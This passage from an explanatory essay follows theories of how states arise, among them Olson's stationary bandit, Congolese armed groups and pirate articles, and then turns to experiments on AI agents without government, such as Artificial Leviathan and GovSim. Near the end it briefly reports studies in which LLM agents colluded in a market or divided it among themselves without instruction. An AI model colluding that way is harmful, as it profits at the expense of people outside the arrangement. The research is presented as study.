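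The economist Murray Rothbard objected in 1977 that no actual state had arisen in this way, and that agencies which share a judge are still separate agencies. Tyler Cowen, another economist, argued in 1992 that separate agencies may not remain competitors for long. If they can cooperate well enough to settle their clients' disputes, they can also cooperate to raise prices and shut out new agencies. Nozick simply assumed that a dominant agency would respect its clients' rights. Clients can restrain an agency by leaving it, but they lose this power once it dominates the area, and then little except that respect stops it from exploiting them.

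### Bandits who settle down

The sociologist Charles Tilly compared European states to protection rackets in a 1985 essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*. A racketeer charges people for protection against a danger he creates himself, and Tilly thought kings had often done much the same. Kings needed money and soldiers to defeat their rivals, and to get them they had to tax their subjects, suppress opponents at home and protect the people who paid. Over time these activities produced treasuries, courts and officials, although nobody had set out to build a state.

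The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why such a ruler may still be better than none. When several bands of bandits roam an area, each takes everything it finds, because whatever it leaves will go to the next band. People then have little reason to produce anything. A bandit strong enough to keep the others out, whom Olson called a stationary bandit, can take a regular share instead, so he gains if his victims produce more. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed people heavily in the 1920s but suppressed roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

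Suppose people produce 100 units when there is no tax and 100(1 − *t*) when the bandit takes a fraction *t* of their output. His revenue is then

100*t*(1 − *t*)

A tax of 20 percent brings the ruler 16 units, and so does a tax of 80 percent, because people then produce only 20. He collects the most at 50 percent, when they produce 50 and he takes 25. Self-interest therefore stops him from taking everything, but not from taking half and reducing output by half.

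He will tax less if he also owns part of the economy. If he receives a fifth of all income left after tax, his total income is

100(1 − *t*)[*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*)]

which is highest when *t* is 37.5 percent. Output is then 62.5, and the ruler and his subjects get 31.25 each. If he had kept the tax at 50 percent, he would have got 30 and they would have got 20. He gives up some tax revenue because his own farms and workshops suffer from the tax too. Olson applied the same reasoning to democracy. A ruling majority earns a large part of a country's income, so it has more to lose from high taxes than a king does. In this example, rulers who received half of the income left after tax would not want to tax at all, if they had no public services to pay for.

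All this assumes that the bandit expects to stay. Suppose people have produced 50 units because they expect a 50 percent tax. He can take 25 now and every year after, which is worth 25/(1 − δ) to him. Or he can seize all 50 now, after which nobody will produce anything for him. Taxing is better only if δ is above 0.5. If he thinks he has only a 40 percent chance of still being there next year, taxing is worth about 42, so he plunders.

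People who understand this will not trust every promise he makes. Seizing everything brings him 1/*t* times as much as a year's tax, so they can believe a promise to tax at rate *t* only if *t* is at least 1 − δ. The lowest rate a ruler can credibly promise is 10 percent if his δ is 0.9 and 70 percent if it is 0.3. Olson thought this was why subjects might sincerely wish their king a long life and accept his son as heir, since a king who expects his family to rule after him has more reason not to seize everything now.

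### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

The central government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has lost direct control of much of the country's east, where many armed groups rule villages and mines. One of them, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in 2017. It held censuses, collected a monthly poll tax from 38,480 adults and taxed businesses at a rate meant to compete with the government's. It also had courts, a logo and an anthem.

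*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018, published in final form in 2020) examined when such groups settle down. Surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites since 1995, mainly from the memories of village elders and people who worked in mining. The study then used changes in the world prices of two minerals, coltan and gold. Coltan is bulky, and porters carry it out in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can block the road and tax each load. Its price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram in 2000, after Sony announced a new games console that used it, and collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. A miner finds at most about ten grams of gold a day and can easily hide it.

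When coltan prices rose, armed groups settled at coltan mines, taxed the loads and protected the miners. Sánchez de la Sierra reports that doubling the US price raised an index of these activities by 0.16 standard deviations. When gold prices rose, groups settled mostly in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and doubling the gold price raised the index there by 0.33 standard deviations. The estimates use logged prices, so if the logarithms are natural, these effects correspond to prices multiplying by about 2.7, not doubling. Higher gold prices also led groups to tax food markets and set up tax offices. Higher coltan prices had the opposite effect on tax offices in the villages, perhaps because roadblocks brought in money with less work.

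The study used US prices because armed groups in Congo could hardly have caused them to change. The histories depend on villagers' memories, but villagers probably remember who ruled them better than they remember coltan prices.

Four kinds of armed group ruled these villages. The table shows how often households considered each kind legitimate, and how often each protected the village and ran a tax office there.

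| Ruler of the village | Seen as legitimate | Protected the village (share of years) | Ran a tax office (share of years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia from the village | 75% | 59% | 47% |
| Units of the Congolese army | 69% | 72% | 16% |
| Regional militia | 20% | 28% | 68% |
| Groups from outside the area | 17% | 29% | 68% |

Army units are included here because soldiers often ran protection rackets for their own profit. Villagers seem to have judged a ruler more by whether he protected them than by how well organized his government was.

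To estimate how these groups affected people's welfare, Sánchez de la Sierra combined cattle purchases, the number of weddings (which are costly) and the number of people moving in into an index. It was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia ruled the village, and 0.32 higher when an army unit did, than when there was no settled ruler. Groups from outside made no reliable difference. Armed groups may choose villages that are about to prosper, so he also compared villages before and after a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups leave. The estimated benefit of militia rule was then 0.71 standard deviations, and there was again no reliable benefit from outside groups.

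Sánchez de la Sierra concludes that a state can benefit its subjects when it grows out of popular mobilization, which would support both the contract and the conquest accounts. But most of the benefit from militias came from regional ones, which only a fifth of households thought legitimate. A ruler may therefore improve people's lives without their approval. Olson's argument doesn't depend on approval either, but it can explain why outside groups brought no measurable benefit only if those groups took all the gains for themselves or expected to leave sooner.

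### When a bandit loses his territory

*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of a short horizon more directly. The FDLR, an armed group descended from the Rwandan forces and militias that committed the 1994 genocide, was notorious for pillage and sexual violence. Yet in the chiefdom of Basile, which it controlled until 2009, it ran courts and rarely attacked residents. Each year it took about $500 per village in poll taxes and about $83 by pillage.

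In 2009, 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove the FDLR out of most of these villages. The group retreated to a nearby forest, from which it could still raid the villages but no longer tax them regularly. The share of villages it taxed fell from 96 to 17 percent. The chance that it would pillage a village in a given year, previously 9 percent, rose by 23 percentage points relative to villages elsewhere. A former member of an armed group told the researchers that a bandit is your friend only if he gets something out of it.

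Henn and colleagues found no clear increase in FDLR attacks meant to punish villagers for helping the army, and no increase in attempts to conquer territory. The evidence comes from only 18 villages, nearly all in one chiefdom, so something else that happened there could have affected the result. The operation also took away both the group's current income and its future in the area. Some of the pillage may therefore have come from an immediate need for food and money, which would have arisen even if the FDLR had expected to return.

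Negotiating with rebels seems to carry a different risk. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form, though it did not lead to plunder.

A long horizon also helps less when the bandit has rivals. Skaperdas (2008) argues in *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars* that rivals in civil wars who care about the future may prefer to fight. The coltan boom fits this argument. The share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, so many groups probably had to fight for a mine before they could settle there and protect it.

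### Crops that are easy to seize

Cassava, a starchy root, is hard to tax for much the same reason as gold. A farmer can leave it in the ground until he needs it, and it rots soon after he digs it up. But wheat and rice ripen at a known time and have to last until the next harvest, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry away his share. The political scientist James Scott observed that no state in recorded history has been built on cassava.

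In *The Origin of the State* (2022), Mayshar, Moav and Pascali use this difference to challenge an older theory that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and that this surplus made it possible to support rulers and officials. They argue that taxation created the surplus, because without taxes the population would have grown until it ate any extra food. If a ruler takes part of the grain, the land supports fewer farmers, but each of them produces more because there is more land per person, and the ruler takes the difference.

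Their first test used 1,248 societies, most of which observers had described in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. They ranked each society on a five-step scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that relied mainly on cereals ranked 0.70 steps higher on average than the rest. But a state might also make its subjects grow cereals, so Mayshar and colleagues predicted each society's main crop from how many more calories cereals could yield than roots in the local climate. With this method, growing cereals raised a society by more than one step, about the difference between having no chief and having a minor one. The land's productivity made no difference once they accounted for the cereal advantage.

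They also followed the territories of 159 present-day countries over time. After Columbus, crops such as maize and potatoes spread between continents, changing both how much food the land could yield and how much more cereals yielded than roots. Government became more complex where cereals' advantage grew, but not where the land merely became more productive.

These results make the surplus theory less convincing, but they don't show that cereals mattered because of taxation. Stored grain also attracts robbers, is easy to trade and may need somebody to manage it if it is held in common, all of which could encourage people to accept a ruler. The direct evidence on taxation comes from only 56 societies. The Inca empire is consistent with the taxation theory even though its people ate a lot of potatoes, because they also grew maize and freeze-dried potatoes into a food that kept for years, which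 gave their rulers plenty to seize.

### Subjects who act together

According to Boyce and Bruner, William the Conqueror declared all of England his own after 1066, and sometimes took back land he had sold so he could resell it to a higher bidder. King John later taxed his barons a seventh of the value of their holdings and seized church lands. In 1215 about 2,000 nobles and knights marched on London and forced him to accept Magna Carta, which forbade him to raise taxes without the consent of a council of nobles or to take property without due process.

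The barons together could evidently defeat the king, so we need to explain why they had put up with so much. Barry Weingast modelled this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). A ruler faces two groups of subjects and can stay in power as long as one of them supports him. In the example below, each group starts with 8 units. The ruler may take 3 units from each group or from group A only. A group loses 1 unit if it challenges him, and he has to return what he took only if both groups do so. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

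| What the groups do | He takes 3 from both | He takes 3 from A only |
|---|---|---|
| Both challenge him | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Only A challenges | 4, 5 | 4, 8 |
| Only B challenges | 5, 4 | 5, 7 |
| Neither challenges | 5, 5 | 5, 8 |

If the ruler robs both groups, A and B, they face an assurance game, and each should challenge him if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so. But a clever ruler robs only A. B then does better by staying out, whatever A does, and A is not strong enough to stop him alone.

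Group B may still help A if it fears being next. Suppose that once B stands aside, the groups never help each other again and the ruler takes 3 from both in every later year. B then gets 8 this year and 5 in each later year if it stands aside, compared with 7 this year and 8 in each later year if it helps. Helping is at least as good for B if δ is 0.25 or more. But if B is confident that the ruler will only ever rob A, it has no reason to help, however much it cares about the future. Rulers can therefore stay in power by favouring one group, and can strengthen its loyalty by sharing what they take from the other.

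Weingast used the model to explain England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown attacked the political rights of its Whig opponents, and their Tory rivals mostly accepted it. James II then turned on the Tories too. The two parties united against him in 1688 and set out in the Declaration of Rights what a monarch must not do. Such a document helps even if no court can enforce it, because both groups then know in advance which acts they should resist together. It resembles the public classification of conduct in Hadfield and Weingast's later model of law, except that here the offender is the ruler.

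Magna Carta listed acts forbidden to the king and named who should respond to them. One clause allowed 25 barons to seize his castles and lands if he broke the charter's terms. This arrangement failed in 1215. The Pope annulled the charter within weeks, and the king and his barons went to war. Later kings reissued it without that clause, and the charter gradually gained authority.

Weingast treats each group as if it were one person, which leaves out the free-rider problem within the group. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1971 that a single person hardly affects whether a revolution succeeds, risks his life by joining, and enjoys the results even if he stays home. People can use a written limit to judge when to resist, but each would still prefer others to take the risk.

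### Elites who share privileges

Rulers must also deal with other people who command soldiers. Douglass North, John Wallis and Weingast argue in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) that most states in history have kept the peace by giving such people privileges that they would lose in a war. Suppose each of two armed lords gets 5 a year from his land and could expect 7 from attacking the other. If each also has the sole right to sell salt in his district, worth another 4 as long as trade is safe, peace brings him 9 and he has no reason to attack. His customers pay for this peace through higher salt prices. If a reformer abolishes the monopoly to help them, peace brings the lord only 5 and he may start a war.

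North and his colleagues call this a limited access order, because it depends on keeping most people from trading freely or forming their own organizations. In an open access order, which they think exists only in a minority of countries today, anyone may start a business or a party, and competition makes it hard for rulers to keep privileges for themselves. They argue that countries move from limited to open access when elites first secure the rule of law for each other, create organizations that outlive their members, and bring all armed forces under political control. These protections may later spread to everyone else.

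Such bargains can fail when one party grows stronger. Skaperdas describes how the United States for decades admitted no new free state without also admitting a slave state, which let the South use the Senate to block laws that threatened its interests. The North's population and industry grew faster than the South's, the bargain stopped reflecting the balance of power, and civil war followed. While it lasted, the bargain kept the peace between two groups of free citizens at the expense of enslaved people, who had no part in it.

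The theory is better at explaining why elites resist reform than why some of them eventually share their rights with everyone. The category of limited access orders is also very broad. It includes both Aztec Mexico and medieval England, so we can't infer much about how heavily a state preys on its subjects from knowing that it belongs to the category.

### A balance between state and society

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a state strong enough to control violence and a society organized well enough to control the state. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, while a society that is too strong may prevent any state from forming, as the Tiv of Nigeria did by accusing men who became too powerful of witchcraft. Acemoglu and Robinson stress that people without a state are not necessarily free, because custom may restrict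 them severely.

The corridor lies between these extremes. In it, state and society both grow stronger because each has to keep up with the other. The contest success function shows why this might happen only when the two are fairly evenly matched. If *m* is 3 and the two sides are equal, a 10 percent increase in society's strength raises its chance of prevailing from 50 to 57 percent. If society is only a third as strong as the state, the same increase raises its chance from 3.6 to 4.7 percent, so people may not think it worth the effort. Ancient Athens is one of the book's examples of a society keeping up. Its citizens could vote each year to exile one man for ten years, even if he had committed no crime.

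The strength of state and society is hard to measure separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain. If a democracy collapses, one can always say afterwards that it had left the corridor. "Society" also includes people who want different things, and a well-organized group may use the state against the rest, as Weingast's model predicts. In 2020, Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter objected to research on strong states more generally. Stronger neighbours tended to conquer rich places that had weak states, so the rich countries that survive would have strong states even if strength had not made them rich.

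### Captains and quartermasters

Pirate crews of the early eighteenth century had a simpler way of restraining their rulers. A crew needed one person to command it in battle, but a captain with that much power could also take the others' food and loot. Leeson, in *An-arrgh-chy: The Law and Economics of Pirate Organization* (2007), describes how crews divided power between two elected officers. The captain had full command only when the ship was fighting, chasing or fleeing. The quartermaster distributed food, divided the loot, settled quarrels and carried out punishments. Crews could vote out either officer, and did remove captains for cowardice, cruelty or bad judgement.

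Before a voyage, a pirate crew agreed to written articles. Under Bartholomew Roberts's articles, the captain and quartermaster each got two shares of the loot, the three next officers one and a half, other officers one and a quarter, and everyone else one. Suppose a crew of 80 has three officers who get one and a quarter shares, and it captures goods worth 8,425 coins. There are 84.25 shares, so an ordinary sailor gets 100 coins and the captain 200. If the captain could take half the loot and leave the others to divide the rest, each sailor would get only about 51. But the quartermaster holds the loot, and everyone knows from the articles what his share should be. All the sailors would know at once if the captain had cheated them, and they are armed and outnumber him.

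Leeson contrasts pirates with the crews of merchant ships, whose captains were often brutal. Merchant ships' owners stayed on land and gave the captain wide powers so that sailors would not neglect or steal the owners' property. The owners would hardly have let sailors choose the man meant to watch them. Pirates had stolen their ships, so they had no absent owner to satisfy and could choose a captain who suited them.

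Much of the evidence for pirate government comes from *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724), a book of uncertain authorship that mixes reliable reports with invention. Even if crews governed themselves as well as the book suggests, they had advantages that a country's subjects lack. They could meet on one deck, inspect the loot and replace the captain the same day. Their articles did not protect the merchant sailors they robbed.

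## What do artificial agents do when nobody governs them?

Nearly everyone in the cases so far had grown up under some kind of government, and had property, friends or enemies before order broke down. With software agents, a researcher can start without any of this, then change a single rule and repeat the experiment. Some agents learn everything by trial and error during the experiment, but others run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about property, government and war.

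### Fighting over apples

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to repeat the actions that earned more. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind let two such agents gather apples in a simple video game. Either agent could fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while. Firing earned no reward and took time, but removing the other agent left more apples for the shooter. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

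In the same year, Julien Pérolat and colleagues published a version in which agents shared an orchard, where apples grew back faster if more remained nearby. At first the agents harvested too clumsily to do much damage, but as they improved, they stripped the orchard. Later they learned to knock each other out with the beam, and the apples partly recovered because fewer agents were picking them. These agents had no notion of honour or reputation, so of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, competition fits their behaviour best.

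Long (2019), in the Harvard undergraduate thesis *Escaping the State of Nature*, proposed applying Hobbes to such agents directly, arguing that they resemble the people in *Leviathan* because they are self-interested, roughly equal and entirely mechanical. In Long's "Civilization Game", the agents took account of how the others were learning and could vote by majority to set up a sovereign, who then changed their rewards. Long reports that these agents learned to cooperate. But the experiment leaves out the hardest part of Hobbes's problem, because a sovereign who can change rewards directly doesn't need soldiers or officials to obey him.

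### Nine agents with food and land

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang et al., 2024) examined whether LLM agents would set up a sovereign on their own. Its nine agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land and ate 1 unit of food a day. It could take one action a day: farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away. A day's farming produced food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Each agent remembered the last 30 events it had taken part in.

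An agent facing a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, the two fought, and an agent one standard deviation stronger than its opponent would win only 55 percent of the time, so the agents were nearly equal, as Hobbes thought people were. If the victim conceded, it permanently became the robber's subordinate. It could no longer refuse the robber anything, but the robber was supposed to protect it from others. If a superior later submitted to another agent, all its subordinates went with it.

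In all four runs with the standard settings, the agents ended up under a single sovereign. In the one run that Dai and colleagues describe day by day, this happened on day 21. The table gives averages over 85 runs, most of which used at least one non-standard setting.

| Share of all actions | Before there was one sovereign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
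| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offer to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Offer that the other agent accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

With nine agents each acting once a day, robberies fell from about seven every two days to one every three days. Dai and colleagues describe the result as a peaceful commonwealth with flourishing trade. The fall in robbery is large, but the trade is less impressive because agents still rejected about 70 percent of offers.

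Agents with shorter memories took longer to reach this point. Dai and colleagues tried memories of 30, 20 and 10 events, and of a single day. They report in one passage that a sovereign took more than 90 days on average to emerge with a one-day memory, and in another that none emerged. When agents lost their memories each time they became a superior or a subordinate, the process took 36 days instead of 21. Groups of 5 and 15 agents behaved much like the group of nine, but all these groups are too small to test Hume's doubts about cooperation among a thousand people.

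### How much of Hobbes was already in the rules?

The submission rule makes a single sovereign very likely whatever the agents are like, because an agent that submits to another can never become independent again. Nine agents start out independent, so after eight submissions by independent agents, only one is left. At one submission every three days, that would take 24 days. The simulation can therefore show how quickly a sovereign emerges, but it is weak evidence that agents would choose to have one and keep him.

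In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that subjects' obligation to the sovereign lasts only as long as he can protect them. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, subordinates had to obey their superior even if he protected nobody and took all their food. The rules also barred them from resisting him, which accounts for some of the fall in resisted robberies.

The land was not very scarce either. A day of farming ten units of land produces 5 units of food on average, enough for five days, with only a one-in-ten chance of producing less than 1. Agents could have lived by farming and left each other alone. One reason they didn't may be that Dai and colleagues told them, in the prompt that began every decision, to put their own pleasure and social position first. The agents were also told that they felt suspicious of others, and that a successful robbery would improve their position but farming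 would not. In one passage of the prompt, Dai and colleagues ranked glory above self-preservation, which is an odd choice for a test of Hobbes, who relied on the fear of death to make people want peace.

The prompt also explains part of the effect of memory. Dai and colleagues told an agent facing robbery to concede only after losing to the same robber many times. An agent that remembers only one day cannot know it has lost many times, so it will keep fighting.

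Dai and colleagues also chose the agents' characteristics partly for "maintaining convergence toward emergent social order". Most changes to those characteristics made little difference, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But one technical setting made a large difference. LLMs normally choose their words partly at random, and this setting can restrict the model to its more probable answers. When the restriction was strong, the agents only robbed and resisted, and order came late or never. Dai and colleagues had designed the prompts so that the most probable answer would also be the most rational one. If this worked, their most rational agents stayed in the state of war. When the restriction was almost lifted, agents sometimes chose actions that did not exist in the simulation, such as "party".

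The model's training data probably also included Hobbes, since *Leviathan* and countless summaries of it are on the internet. The prompt contains words such as "commonwealth", "glory" and "violent death", so the model may simply be continuing a story from its training data. Dai and colleagues are fairly careful about this kind of objection. They say that their prompts and constraints can produce a Hobbesian pattern, and do not claim that the agents want anything as people do.

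A better test would remove the suggestive words. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran something like this test in a different environment. Six agents each started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 per day, plus a little each time they used the model, so an agent with no income ran out within two weeks. Agents could earn energy by solving computer security puzzles, with three available per day, and could give energy to each other. Zhang and Shang did not tell them how to treat one another.

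In twelve such worlds, the agents earned 944 units of energy and made 86 gifts or loans totaling 135 units. Thirty-four of these transfers went to agents that lacked the energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients were still running after it. But in two worlds, no agent gave or lent anything. In a separate world with no work to do, the agents talked a lot but transferred nothing.

When Zhang and Shang deleted the sentence that told agents to survive, the agents helped others that were running out of energy about as often as before. Replacing political words with neutral symbols did not stop the agents from competing for control of the work. But when agents could continue after their energy ran out, transfers fell from 41 to 1. Whether agents needed energy to continue therefore seems to have mattered more than the wording, though each comparison used only four worlds. The agents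 could not take energy from each other by force, so we can't tell from these worlds whether they would have fought.

### A lake that doubles every month

Most research on LLM agents without a government has instead studied overuse of shared resources. The usual test is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then discuss what happened. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the stock collapses. In two other versions, the agents share a pasture or pollute a river.

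If each of the five agents catches 10 tonnes a month from a full lake of 100, the remaining 50 double to 100 and they can continue indefinitely. If each catches 12, the stock after regrowth is 80 tonnes at the end of the first month and 40 at the end of the second. In the third month they try to catch 60 tonnes, but only 40 are left. Each agent has then caught 32 tonnes, compared with 120 in a year at 10 tonnes a month.

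Once the group is catching 50 tonnes from a full lake, each extra tonne caught today means two fewer next month. All five agents share that loss, so one agent can gain by taking more than the others, as in the earlier example of the four fishers.

The best model of 2024 sustained the resource for all twelve months in fewer than 54 percent of runs, and most models did far worse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. Piatti and colleagues found that agents did considerably better when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Agents that run on the same model with similar prompts often act alike, so that assumption may be more accurate for them than for people.

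Agents' relations with each other also matter, even if they exist only in the prompt. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents in the fishery how they got on, such as how favourably they regarded each other or how far they trusted what the others said. The researchers tested three kinds of relation with each of four older models. In 10 of the 12 combinations, groups of three agents managed the lake clearly better when all were on good terms than when all were on bad terms.

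But compared with telling agents nothing, telling them that they were on good terms helped one model substantially in several settings, made little difference to another, and had mixed effects on the other two. Even a statement that relations were neutral changed the results. Shen and colleagues' findings make it more likely that the suspicion in Dai and colleagues' prompt contributed to the robberies.

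In the original game, the agents can always save the lake by catching less. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds harsher versions. In one, the lake can only just support all five agents. In the harshest, fishing cannot support them all, however fairly they share the catch, so some will starve unless they have savings from better times. Letting the agents make their own rules helped when fish were abundant but not under fatal scarcity. The harsher versions test Hirshleifer's condition that incomes must stay above the minimum for survival, which the laboratory experiments with students could not do.

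### When the agents cannot talk

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed the monthly discussion and compared several ways of asking agents to reason. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model. The table shows the average share of the twelve rounds that the resource lasted, over 50 games. These percentages are not comparable with the 2024 one, which counted only runs that lasted to the end.

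| What the agents had to do before acting | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, then take the most useful action | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Predict what the others would do | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Work out the others' intentions | 29.2% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Test hypotheses about the others' strategies | 80.7% | 35.8% | 23.0% |
| Work out how to divide the resource | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

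One round out of twelve is 8.3 percent, so the agents that tried to work out each other's intentions ruined the river in the first round of every game. The results also differ widely between columns, even though the three versions are almost the same game with a different story. An agent that had mastered the arithmetic would do equally well in all three.

Yuan and colleagues argue that prediction can make matters worse, because an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to act first. Hobbes called this anticipation. Their results only partly support the argument, because two of the three groups whose agents thought about each other did better on average than the group whose agents did not.

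The last row shows what agents can achieve with good advice. Yuan and colleagues had them ask whether one agent's gain was another's loss and, if so, divide the resource according to their numbered roles. The agents still had to notice that dividing the whole pool would use it up. With the full advice, the resource lasted 85 percent of the time on average. Without the part about roles, agents tended to divide everything the pool could hold, which would be 20 tonnes each from a full lake, and leave nothing to grow back. The resource then lasted 58 percent of the time on average.

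In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) also ruled out communication, but they calculated what sensible players could have achieved. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 acted as households sharing an energy reserve. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per night and had 7.25 of its own, so together they needed 11 from the reserve if nobody economized. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started at 30, the level at which it replenished itself fastest. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. The agents knew that heavy use could harm the reserve, but they could not see how much each other agent took.

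All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill by at least 11 kWh per round. In the harshest setting, it could refill by at most 9.17 kWh. Each household then had to save only about 0.46 kWh per night, less than 5 percent of its needs, to preserve the reserve, not counting wear and other losses. But the agents saved too little and practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. On average, this happened between rounds 14 and 20 of 24, depending on the model.

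The damage grows quickly because a smaller reserve replenishes more slowly. It replaces 8.1 kWh per round when it holds 20, 5.1 when it holds 10, and nothing when it is empty. The households' shortage grows from 1.8 kWh per night to 11 unless they cut their use or put some of their own energy into the reserve.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks, one in which a planner acts for the whole group and one in which each household cares only about itself. With a discount factor of 0.95, both the planner and the selfish households preserve the reserve. With a discount factor of 0.9, the selfish households run it down about as badly as the LLM agents did. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the failure, because patient selfish households would have avoided it.

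The agents may have been impatient in the way a person might be, but they may instead have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve recovered. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Asking the models to reason for longer helped Gemini a lot but did not help the other two. The benchmarks assume that the game goes on forever and that each household follows a fixed policy. The agents did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds. If they had known, it would have been sensible to let the reserve run down towards the end.

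Two of the three models were small, cheap versions, so the strongest current models might do better. Even so, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' result weakens the hope that models will manage shared resources merely because they are newer, because the models they tested are much more recent than those in the first GovSim experiments and still failed when the required sacrifice was small.

### Matching is easier than dividing

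LLM agents do better when they only have to agree. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this in 2025 with groups of 24 to 200 agents. Agents met in pairs, and each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise, and each then saw the other's choice. Each agent had a record of only a few of its own recent meetings and was not told that it belonged to a group. Whole groups still settled on a single name, as people did in Centola's experiment.

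Some populations favoured particular names even when an agent on its own had no preference among them, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed which convention the group would adopt. A small committed minority could move a population to a new name. Nobody gains by breaking the convention in this game, so the results are little evidence that people or agents would keep conventions they would like to break.

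It also provides little evidence about cases in which agents have to do different things. Yuan and colleagues had two agents try to collect eight objects in ten steps without communicating. In one version, an object counted only if both agents chose it at once, and agents with a simple prompt succeeded in 97 percent of games. In the other, an object counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and they succeeded in 41 percent. Two copies of the same model tend to choose the same object and then switch in the same way.

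Choosing at random helps only up to a point. If both agents choose from eight objects with the same probabilities, they will pick the same one at least an eighth of the time. They need four steps without a collision to collect all eight objects as fast as possible, with two fewer objects to choose from each time. The chance of this is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27

Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not solve the problem, because these names, unlike possession in the hawk-dove game, do not determine which agent takes what. The agents succeeded in 99 percent of games when Yuan and colleagues asked them to work out a division of labour from their roles and the objects in front of them.

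Agents can also reach an order that people do not want. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which LLM agents colluded in a market or divided it among themselves, although nobody had told them to. Agents that do this cooperate at other people's expense, as the pirates did under their articles.

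## Do punishment and government work among artificial agents?

In most of the simulations so far, agents faced no penalty for overfishing or using too much electricity. Researchers have since given agents many of the remedies people use, including fines, elected managers and laws. Punishment usually raises contributions among people, as long as they direct it at free riders, but the results among agents are much less consistent. In one experiment with agents, contributions fell when fines became available.

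### Practice with a pointless rule

In an early reinforcement learning experiment, published in 2022 by Raphael Köster and colleagues, agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. Eating it left a visible mark on an agent, and other agents earned a reward for punishing marked agents. Punishment came sooner than the poison's effects, and agents learned to avoid the berry better.

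They did better still when a harmless berry was also taboo. The second rule served no purpose in itself, but it gave agents more chances to practise punishing, so they learned to punish sooner. Once others punished reliably, agents learned to obey both rules. Boyd and Richerson had shown that punishment can sustain a pointless rule, and in this experiment such a rule also helped agents learn a useful one. But the second-order free-rider problem did not arise, because agents gained by punishing, like the officials of Törbel who kept half of each fine.

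### Choosing between two groups

These agents learned from a very large number of trials. An LLM agent usually plays a few dozen rounds at most, and its model does not change while it plays. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven such agents played 15 rounds of Gürerk's game, choosing each round between a group with sanctions and one without. The agents could not talk to each other, and the prompt gave them no goal.

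The table compares some of the models with the people in the original experiment. A free rider here is an agent that gave 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | close to 0 (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
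| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's groups ended up contributing nothing. o1-mini's explanations often noted that giving nothing maximized its own payoff. The result for o1-preview comes from a single run, and all these models are now old.

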